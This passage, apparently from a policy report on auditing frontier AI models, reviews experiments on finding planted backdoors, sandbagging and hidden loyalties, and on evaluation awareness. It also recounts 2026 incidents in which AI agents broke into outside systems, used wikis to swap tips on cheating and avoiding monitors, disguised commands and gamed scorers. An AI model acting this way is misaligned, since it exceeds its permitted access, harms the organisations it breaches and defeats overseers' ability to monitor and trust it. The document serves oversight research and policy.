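White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. One tool altered a model's activations to make it more honest, but the models then often gave false confessions. The auditor wasted time on these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. On the hardest quarter of the models, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

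*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) had reached a similar result with models that each kept one secret: a word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. Prefilling and user sampling revealed the instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time. White-box tools also beat guessing from the model's answers alone, but by a smaller margin. Almost no method revealed the secret word when auditors asked for it directly.

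Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the white-box tools fell short because a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, which leaves nothing in its activations for the tools to find. In an earlier draft, white-box tools had looked much stronger on the secret word, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers mixed unrelated conversations into the training. The earlier models had learned so little besides the secret that it affected their activations all the time.

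These results count against the simple argument that auditors need white-box access because it finds more. But the most successful methods involve writing the start of the model's answer or removing the chat format. Chat products don't normally let customers do either, so the auditor needs the developer's cooperation. The developer can provide this access without handing over any weights, which makes it one of the easier requests for a developer to grant.

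Prefilling also depends on the model's answers being true. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested what happens when they aren't. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a particular car, according to a hidden rule. Some models gave true explanations of their rule, some had no training in explaining it, and some gave confident but false explanations. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

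| The model's explanation | Ten decisions only | With the explanation | With the best white-box tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 73.0 | 81.8 | 79.4 |
| Untrained | 75.0 | 76.4 | 79.7 |
| False | 75.0 | 73.1 | 78.7 |

Asking the model was the best method when it answered truthfully. When it lied, asking was worse than not asking, and the white-box tool had a small advantage. That tool uses gradients to estimate how much, and in which direction, each part of the input, such as the car's price, influenced the decision. Most of the other white-box tools gave no reliable improvement. They showed which facts the model was processing but not which ones affected the decision.

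The auditor in this experiment could not choose its ten questions, which puts black-box auditing at a disadvantage. An auditor who could choose, and who suspected that price mattered, would change only the price. The white-box advantage was largest, at about ten points, when the auditor saw only three decisions. White-box access therefore seems most useful when queries are scarce and the model's self-reports are unreliable.

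### What an auditor already knows

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) kept the auditors' access the same and varied what they knew beforehand. The researchers planted a loyalty to one politician in models of three sizes. The models behaved normally with most users but encouraged people with certain extreme views to take harmful action on the politician's behalf. They did so in about 70% of suitable conversations.

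Auditors who did not know the politician's name never exposed the loyalty with any of five black-box techniques, even when they knew what kind of user would trigger it. When they knew the name, their best technique worked in 17% of attempts. Each technique had only 30 attempts per model, so zero successes for one technique on one model could be consistent with a true success rate of nearly 10%, but without the name no technique succeeded on any model. Pasechnik's account had similarly helped visitors to the Soviet biological institutes.

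The training data was more revealing than the queries. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model read 100 random training conversations and rate how worrying each one was. When planted material made up 12.5% of the data, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were planted. When it made up about 3%, one of the three with the worst rating was planted, which would still give an auditor a reason to investigate.

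As with the tampered racks, rare material would probably be missed. If one conversation in 100,000 were planted, a sample of 100 would have a 0.1% chance of including it. The researchers also warn that a more skilled attacker could make the training data look innocent. They did not try white-box tools, so their experiment compares querying the model with inspecting records, and doesn't show whether an auditor could have found the loyalty by examining the weights.

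### Changing whether a model thinks it is being tested

Some tests need deeper access because the auditor has to change something inside the model. For example, a model may behave better whenever it remarks that it might be in a test. Its awareness of the test may cause the better behaviour, or an artificial scenario may cause both the remark and the behaviour. To tell these apart, the auditor has to change the awareness while keeping the scenario the same.

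In a project with OpenAI, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, edited the reasoning that OpenAI's o3 writes out before it acts. The researchers measured how often o3 took covert actions, meaning that it hid or distorted relevant information. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that this rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning.

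The two edits to o3's reasoning pushed its behaviour in opposite directions, so believing it was in a test probably did make o3 behave better. Either edit alone would be less convincing, because tampering with the reasoning might simply have confused o3. If it had, both edits would probably have pushed its behaviour in the same direction.

This experiment requires an auditor to read the model's full reasoning, alter it partway through and have the model continue from the altered version. Black-box access does not allow this. An auditor with only black-box access can add a line to the prompt saying that the situation is real, but that changes the scenario and might make the model more suspicious. A developer could in principle offer the necessary access through a special interface, without providing a copy of the weights.

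A model can also recognise a test without writing that down, so researchers have no sentence to delete and must look for the recognition in the model's activations. They compare activations on prompts that look like tests with activations on prompts that look like ordinary use, and the difference gives them a pattern associated with testing. They then suppress that pattern while the model runs and check whether its behaviour changes. To run this experiment, an auditor must be able to alter activations during a run or ask the developer to do it.

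In 2025, Hua and colleagues altered the activations of a model with a planted habit of behaving differently in tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), this weakened the habit and made the model's answers more like those it gave in normal use. The result is useful evidence for the method because the researchers here knew how the model behaved when it did not suspect a test.

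Anthropic applied the method to two of its frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and Apollo Research says some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's report as calling the increases in Opus 4.6 "modest". *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary, says Mythos Preview became more willing to help with misuse, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Even with its evaluation awareness suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 normally did.

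Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested does not always change its behaviour. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often models favoured their own survival. Suppressing test awareness did not raise the rate in either of the two models tried. Strengthening it in one of them, a version of Llama, cut the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. Before the intervention, that model used words about testing in only 0.8% of its answers, so it may have had little awareness to suppress.

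A model's behavior can also depend on which kind of test it thinks it is taking. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen3-32B prompts from a safety test. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its boundaries. Inserting either kind of reasoning moved compliance in the expected direction in 10 of 11 cases. A developer could therefore report that it had suppressed half of a model's test awareness without affecting the half that made the model cautious.

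The editing experiment showed that o3's test results depended on whether it suspected a test, and gave a rough estimate of the effect's size. It did not show that 24% is the true rate of covert actions in ordinary use, which remains unknown. Suppressing a pattern in the activations may also disturb other processes in the model, which could itself change the model's behaviour.

### How far the results carry over

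The table compares the main experiments. "Truth" is what the researchers knew about the model before the audit.

| Study | Truth | Access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | One planted aim | Three teams with weights and training data, one with queries only | The three teams found it; the one with queries did not |
| Anthropic | The same planted aim | AI auditors with chat, interpretability and data search | 13% alone, 42% with pooled findings |
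| Taylor and colleagues | Two sandbaggers, three honest models | Queries and probes, then retraining | One of five right, then two of five |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Three open saboteurs, two normal models | Anthropic's usual audit | Five of five right |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours | 13 sets of tools | Best black-box tool 58.0%, ordinary chat 35.5%; white-box tools helped only on some easier models |
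| Cywiński and colleagues | Three kinds of planted secret | Black-box and white-box tools | Black-box above 90% on two kinds; white-box lower |
| Zhong and colleagues | 720 planted rules | Ten decisions, with or without one extra tool | White-box ahead only when the model's explanation was missing or false |
| Lamerton and Roger | One planted loyalty | Queries with more or less prior knowledge; training data | Queries found nothing without the name; the data gave warnings |
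| Apollo Research | Not known | Editing the model's reasoning | Covert actions rose without test awareness and fell with it |

Almost all the flaws were planted, and planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a network, whereas a fault that develops over long training may be more spread out. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can vary greatly with how researchers trained the model, and that a tool that works on planted behaviour may not work on natural behaviour.

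Planted flaws can also be harder to find than flaws that arise on their own. The red team trained Cedar and Oak directly to underperform, so the models never had to reason in writing about when to do it. A model that began underperforming without such training might write out its reasoning, which an auditor could read without special tools.

A little evidence comes from behaviour that nobody deliberately planted in the models. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) tested language models for bias by changing a concept inside the network instead of rewording the prompt. This method often found substantial bias where a standard black-box test found little. A different black-box test then confirmed the result, so better queries might have found the bias without access to the model's internals.

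The human games involved very few people. Four teams played the first, and one blue team of three or four people played the second. Another blue team might have trusted the probes and caught Cedar in the first phase. Audits by AI can be repeated many times, but AI auditors have their own weaknesses. The auditor in AuditBench was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and it sometimes had the right evidence but failed to draw the conclusion. A stronger auditor might get more out of white-box tools, or it might just ask better questions.

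Researchers have begun to use stronger auditors. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) has GPT-6 Astra look for planted flaws in medical prediction models using only queries. It gives the auditor the weights of only two models, both without flaws, so that part of the experiment can reveal false alarms but can't show whether having the weights helps the auditor find flaws.

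Finally, no developer in these experiments was trying to deceive the auditors. The red team that made Cedar and Oak came closest, but it had to hand over the real weights and follow a referee's rules. A dishonest developer could give auditors a cleaner model than the one it sells, just as some resellers already supply a different model from the one they advertise. An auditor with white-box access would first have to confirm that the weights on the machine were the ones customers use, and none of these experiments tested whether it could.

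## What auditors of frontier models have been able to see in practice

Developers of closed frontier models have not let outside auditors examine the weights, so auditors have hardly ever had to check that they were examining the right ones. Charnock and colleagues surveyed published evaluation reports in January 2026 and concluded that no outsider had yet tried white-box testing on a closed model. Most public knowledge of these models' internals comes from the developers' own staff.

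### A week of questions

Audits are usually voluntary. Before releasing a model, the developer invites an auditor to query it and sometimes lets the auditor read its written reasoning too. A summary of the audit often appears in the system card, the report that the developer publishes with the model. Auditors typically get only days. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations.

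An auditor with three weeks or less can run existing tests but usually has no time to design new ones, adapt old ones to the model or repeat those that failed. A short review can catch obvious problems, but if it finds no subtle ones, that is only weak evidence that there are none. During a longer review, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so after four weeks the auditor may have tested a version that is never released.

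The quality of black-box access varies. Some developers switch off the filters around the model, or supply a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse. When the ordinary version doesn't explain how to grow a dangerous virus, auditors may not be able to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing to answer. Testing the helpful-only version helps them distinguish the two.

Testers have had deeper access in a few reviews. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of the filters that block dangerous requests, along with details of their design, their known weaknesses and the scores the filters assigned to prompts. With the scores, testers can see how close a blocked prompt came to getting through, which they can't learn from a refusal alone. Charnock and colleagues say this access helped the two institutes identify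 weaknesses more accurately.

Developers have been more guarded about training data, and none appears to have given outside evaluators more than an outline, such as which topics the data included or left out. This gap matters because in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, a sample of the training data contained signs of a problem when queries found nothing. Charnock and colleagues used only public information, so some auditors may have seen more.

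### What queries have found

Black-box testing has a good record of finding problems. From late 2024, Apollo Research showed that five leading models would deceive people to achieve a goal. In its tests, models disabled oversight mechanisms, tried to copy their own weights elsewhere, underperformed on purpose and maintained a deception when questioned repeatedly. A tester can observe all of this from what a model writes and does, without examining its activations.

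Auditors can also use queries to measure dangerous skills. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had hacked another company, it cited the UK institute's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long, multi-step attacks. Such tests alert auditors to what a model can do, but they don't show whether it will attack a real company unasked, as OpenAI's agents did that month.

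Outsiders can often detect weak safeguards too. The nine reporters who tested Grok found that its new restrictions did not always work, using only the public product.

Remote querying works better than inspection for checking which model users are served. The audit of resellers' endpoints found mismatches that an inspector examining weights at the developers' offices would have missed, because they arose at the resellers' end. A developer could also change the model behind its own service after an audit, and somebody would have to keep querying the live product to notice.

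### Recognising a test without saying so

According to their system cards, the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark has included speculation that the model might be in a test. An auditor who can read the reasoning can count such remarks. Apollo Research reports a rate of 0.8% for this stated evaluation awareness in Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

Anthropic also looked inside the model, using probes and a tool that turns activations into text. It found unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, about eight times the spoken rate. Descriptions from a later Anthropic method, which also puts activations into words, showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it.

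Apollo Research does not specify whether the 0.8% and 6.5% are shares of conversations, single answers or something else, and it does not name the model behind the 16%. The increase from 6.5% to 16% could come from a better tool, a different model or different tests. The gap between 0.8% and 6.5% is more informative because both figures describe Mythos Preview.

An auditor who sees only outputs misses the 6.5%, because in these cases the model's text does not mention a test. The model's behaviour doesn't settle the matter either, since a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test can give the same answer as one that would have behaved well anyway. If the auditor asks the model whether it suspected a test, the reply may also leave the suspicion out.

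Suppose a model recognises 6.5% of test queries and always answers those safely. If recognition is spread evenly across the tests, it has little effect on what an auditor can conclude. After 10,000 clean answers, the auditor's upper limit on the failure rate is about 3.2 in 10,000, compared with 3 in 10,000 if the model recognised none. At 16% recognition, the limit is about 3.6 in 10,000. But recognition may be concentrated in some kinds of test. A test of whether a model would sabotage its developer needs an elaborate invented scenario, which is probably easier to recognise than an ordinary request for help with a spreadsheet. If a model recognised nearly all the sabotage tests, clean results on them would be almost worthless, even if the overall recognition rate were low.

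The internal figures are estimates too. The probes in the sandbagging game reacted to double negatives, and a probe for evaluation awareness might react to prompts that are merely odd. Outsiders would need access to activations to check Anthropic's figures, and Apollo Research argues that auditors should have that access.

### Who noticed the break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools, had broken into its systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agent took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face could follow the agent's actions in detail, but it did not know which model was responsible.

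The agents numbered in the hundreds and belonged to OpenAI, which had set them hacking exercises in an environment it believed was isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main intrusion began on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 19 July an alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own network. OpenAI connected this to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), citing an OpenAI talk, reports that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them.

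People inside OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand the significance of these findings. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert in June also failed to stop the evaluation. By then, OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026).

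OpenAI had software that monitors agents' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. Still, the evidence was in the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI could have read and Hugging Face could not.

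The Australian break-in took much longer to come out. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending hacked a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to trace what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, at an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff found the message the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

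*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists similar cases at other companies. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests. It discovered this by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. If each incident occurred in a single run, an auditor who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding at least one.

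| Incident | When | Who is known to have noticed | Who told the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face | From 11 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5 days, then 10 |
| OpenAI agent in Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | Australia's prime minister, 24 September | 97 days |
| Anthropic models in three organisations | Not given | Anthropic | Anthropic, 30 July | Unknown |
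| Meta model in one company | Not given | Not given | Meta, 5 August | Unknown |
| Google model in three companies | May | Not given | Google, 18 September, after a newspaper asked | About four months |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | From 24 May | A moderator, in June | Independent researchers, early September | Over three months |

The Meta and Google incidents also happened during security tests, run by a startup called Irregular. Irregular said the Meta case involved a test-environment fault that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Early disclosure by one company can therefore help others find the same fault, while a delay leaves them exposed to it.

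Outsiders did best when agents left traces on public pages. For about two months, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, as a message board. A moderator found the messages in June and started deleting them, according to SiliconANGLE, but independent researchers did not publish an explanation until September. Fortune (2026) reports that they attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents, many of which shared tips on cheating and avoiding human monitors. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, and public server logs showed much of the traffic coming through a cloud service that OpenAI uses, according to tbreak. Further research, also covered by Fortune (2026), traced agents to a chemistry wiki built by a schoolteacher and to a Vanderbilt University page of visitor statistics. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, found that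 agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website.

This kind of investigation is a fair equivalent of national technical means, because the investigators didn't need OpenAI's permission. But anyone can invent an account name, and an agent that stays off public pages leaves outsiders nothing to find.

Pre-release audits would probably not have helped, because the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and outside auditors would not normally have seen it. Similarly, inspectors at Tuwaitha walked past other buildings on their way to the declared reactors. The Next Web notes that European reporting rules may not cover the model either, though *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission has asked both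 companies for information.

Iraq was hiding its work, but OpenAI's leaders seem not to have understood what their own agents were doing. If an auditor had asked them in June to list every model with internet access, they could have answered honestly and still been wrong, because a developer can declare only what its own monitoring has found.

### Six days inside OpenAI

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack. Two of the investigators came from METR, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, under contract to METR. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Their investigation was about as close as anyone has come to an on-site inspection of a model used only inside a company.

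The investigators' access was also the reverse of what auditors ordinarily get. They had internal records and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not query the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

The records contained information that Hugging Face could not have learned from its logs. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. In its first announcement, OpenAI had said they were trying to steal the solutions to their test.

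Many of these agents had exercises that were impossible by mistake. They had already found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but wrongly believed the scorer would check their method. A company can lock up answers if agents are stealing them, but if agents are stuck on impossible tasks, it needs to fix the tasks and train agents to stop, which OpenAI says it is now doing.

The investigators first worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had found by searching for any agent that used the main message board. With the larger set, they corrected several points. For example, they learned that what they had taken for a phase of a project was the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work.

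To test whether the new set was complete, they also picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. IAEA inspectors at Tuwaitha had no comparable way to check what was missing. But the test relied on OpenAI's copy of the board, and it could not detect agents that communicated only by other means.

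Weapons inspectors sometimes find that people have altered the records, and in this case the AI agents themselves had tried to. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised the command it was running at least once. METR saw only small experiments that were easy to spot, but it could not rule out more ambitious tampering that left no trace.

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards that agents had used in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's network. The seven agreed questions did not include how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. It allowed thirty extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR states that, apart from the redactions it describes, OpenAI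 removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers can at least see how much access the investigators had, as with a chemical weapons inspection.

The investigators also depended on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of the work, because there were more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and they could not read them all themselves. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them. An auditor in this position would do better to use another company's model as well, if the developer allowed that model to see the transcripts.

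METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. It stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected its judgement calls about wording and redactions. An inspector with a treaty right of entry has less reason to worry that a harsh report will prevent future inspections.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. Transcripts show what the agents did in July, but finding out whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances would require running the model again.

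### Incidents that nobody has counted

The Decoder reports that METR has a list of 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' wishes, escaped from a test or made up results. Nobody knows what fraction of all such incidents these are. In October OpenAI disclosed four more cases, two of which it classed as critical. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company had not discovered or disclosed those two until months after they happened.

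The available figures don't give a reliable failure rate either. Anthropic's three incidents in 141,000 runs work out to one in 47,000, but the runs were tests, not ordinary use, and the count includes only the incidents the review caught.

Comparing two independent searches could give a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. Suppose a developer's review finds 20 incidents, outside researchers find 10, and five appear on both lists. The developer has found half of the outsiders' incidents, so it has probably found about half of all incidents, which makes the total around 40. The two lists together contain 25, leaving about 15 that nobody has found. The real number would probably be higher, because incidents that are easy for one side to find are often easy for the other. Outsiders would need an actual developer's complete list, including undisclosed incidents, to make this estimate.

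## Laws and proposals on auditors' access to models

Outsiders have nearly always needed a developer's agreement to examine a closed frontier model before release. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has had the power to demand access. How much access it should demand depends on the purpose of an audit, which auditors disagree about.

### Do auditors need to see inside?

Casper and colleagues argued in early 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. With black-box access, auditors can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so their results depend heavily on which ones they think of. They also can't test a model separately from the filters around it. Casper and colleagues also criticized a claim Google made in 2021, while lobbying the EU on a draft of its AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code.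 They called the claim unsubstantiated.

Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, replied in February 2024 with *Black box auditing is fine*, a post on her blog mathbabe. O'Neil argues that an audit should establish whether a system is harming people, and that the engineers who fix it should work out why. She sees a conflict of interest if auditors also do the repairs, since they might look only for problems they could fix. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she does not care what its reasoning looks like.

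This position is sound for systems that have already made many decisions about real people. Suppose a bank's software has handled 200,000 loan applications, half from each of two groups, and approved 60% of one group and 59% of the other. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.2 percentage points, so the auditor can establish without reading any code that this gap is almost certainly not due to chance.

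But O'Neil's method needs more than queries, because it relies on the full record of past decisions, which companies hand over or regulators demand. Casper and colleagues would probably class that record as outside-the-box information, so the two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest.

A law on loan software could reasonably give auditors access only to outcomes and records. An unreleased frontier model has no such records, and its worst failures may be too rare to appear in them anyway. A model that recognises tests could also pass them consistently and still misbehave elsewhere. Black-box tools have often outperformed white-box ones in later experiments, but Casper and colleagues are right that auditors may need more than outputs to find these problems, so a law on frontier models needs to allow for that access.

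### How EU law escalates

The AI Act makes the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, responsible for supervising general-purpose models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that it can use in sequence:

1. Under Article 91 it can require information, such as technical documentation and summaries of training data.
2. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model itself.
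3. Under Article 93 it can require the developer to reduce a risk or, in an extreme case, to withdraw the model from the market.

These powers are backed by fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

The official text, the European Commission's *Article 92*, allows the AI Office to evaluate a model only if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, meaning one serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. An alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can prompt a systemic-risk investigation. Before evaluating a model, the office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal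 testing and safeguards.

The nuclear test ban treaty follows a similar order, with sensors first and inspectors afterwards. However, the AI Office starts with documents from the developer, while a seismometer abroad doesn't depend on the honesty of the country it monitors. The Scientific Panel could partly make up for this reliance on the developer if its alerts drew on outside evidence.

### What the Commission can demand

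The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. Article 2 of this regulation is the closest thing in force to an inspection right over frontier models. The Commission must specify in each decision what it wants to access, by what means and by when. It can ask for:

- queries through an interface, with a minimum speed
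- source code and model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and possibly more.

Without a minimum speed, a developer could grant access that was too slow to be useful. At one query a minute, a test of 10,000 queries would take a week. The developer must also make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

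If the Commission could modify the system's state, it could run experiments like Apollo Research's editing of o3's reasoning. The reference to employees makes it hard for a developer to claim that a form of access is impossible when its own staff use it every day.

The Commission may also make the developer disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, "to the extent necessary" to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Otherwise, the developer could track the evaluator's questions, as Meta tracked Japanese regulators' searches, and train its next model to pass them.

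The weakness is that the developer runs the servers, and the regulation provides no procedure for confirming that the logging is off. Evaluators with access to the hosting infrastructure could check for themselves, but they would need to know the system well enough to recognise a second log elsewhere.

Access must also be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so a developer could object if the Commission demanded model weights just to check that a report was complete. Although the AI Act lets the Commission demand a model's weights, neither Article 92 nor the regulation mentions a right to enter offices or data centres, arrive unannounced or interview staff. The EU's Digital Services Act does let the Commission inspect the premises of very large online platforms, so European lawmakers had a precedent for such a power.

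For questions about conduct, that is a real gap. METR's investigators got onto OpenAI's premises only because OpenAI had invited them.

### What the Commission has done so far

In spring 2026, before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Christoph cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office could struggle to run several deep evaluations at once, even with hired experts.

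Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the first requests for information had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

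OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents' break-ins that summer. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could begin that month or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had publicly used only the mildest, requesting information, and there was no sign that anyone had examined a model's weights under Article 92.

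Sending the request to all the leading developers was a good idea because, unlike one of the IAEA's rare special inspections, it did not imply that any of them had done something wrong.

The dispute over whether the AI Act covers the break-ins is more serious. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Because the break-ins happened during tests, lawyers told reporters in October, the Commission might have no authority over them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. It would be a stretch to argue that the break-ins fall outside the exemption as testing "in real-world conditions", because that phrase normally means a deliberate trial of a system outside the laboratory, not an accidental escape.

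If the lawyers are right, the Commission can demand the weights of every model on sale in Europe, but perhaps not those of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### Protecting the developer's secrets

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. They must keep the developer's information confidential and maintain suitable security. Before choosing them, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with that developer or others over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert in writing but has no veto.

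This independence test could create a shortage of experts, because the people who know most about testing frontier models have usually learned it by working with developers. Apollo Research says it has worked with all the frontier laboratories on pre-release tests. But the rule does not automatically exclude such people. The Commission can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, and its list of members includes several people who have worked for Apollo Research or METR.

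If the Commission reaches preliminary findings against a developer, the developer has at least 21 days to reply. It can see the documents behind the findings, except for other people's business secrets. Named outside lawyers and experts can usually read the unredacted file on its behalf, but they may not share the contents, even with their client. As in managed access, this keeps secrets from those who could profit from them.

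### "Appropriate" access and two American laws

The EU's Code of Practice covers audits of a more ordinary kind. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta had not when Christoph wrote in May. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to send other developers more requests for information.

Signatories to the code agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the code doesn't list what an evaluator should get in each case. One appendix mentions activations and gradients. Apollo Research reads it as describing access for a developer's own evaluators, while Charnock and colleagues use it to work out what outside evaluators should get.

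American states have relied on disclosure instead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report that includes how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They must regularly send the same office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but allows 72 hours for reporting an incident.

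Neither law gives an auditor the right to query an unreleased model, examine its weights or enter a building. A California developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by disclosing this. In arms control terms, both states require declarations but have no inspectors to check them. Apollo Research warns that evaluation awareness could undermine the assessments on which such laws depend, in which case even an honest declaration might be wrong.

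California's law covers some internal use of models and protects employees who report serious dangers. The European debate could use both features. Inspectors in Iraq and the Soviet Union learned a great deal from insiders, and an engineer who knows the law protects them may be more useful to a regulator than another month of queries.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues try to define "appropriate" precisely. They rate access separately for the model, information about it, and time, then combine the ratings into three levels.

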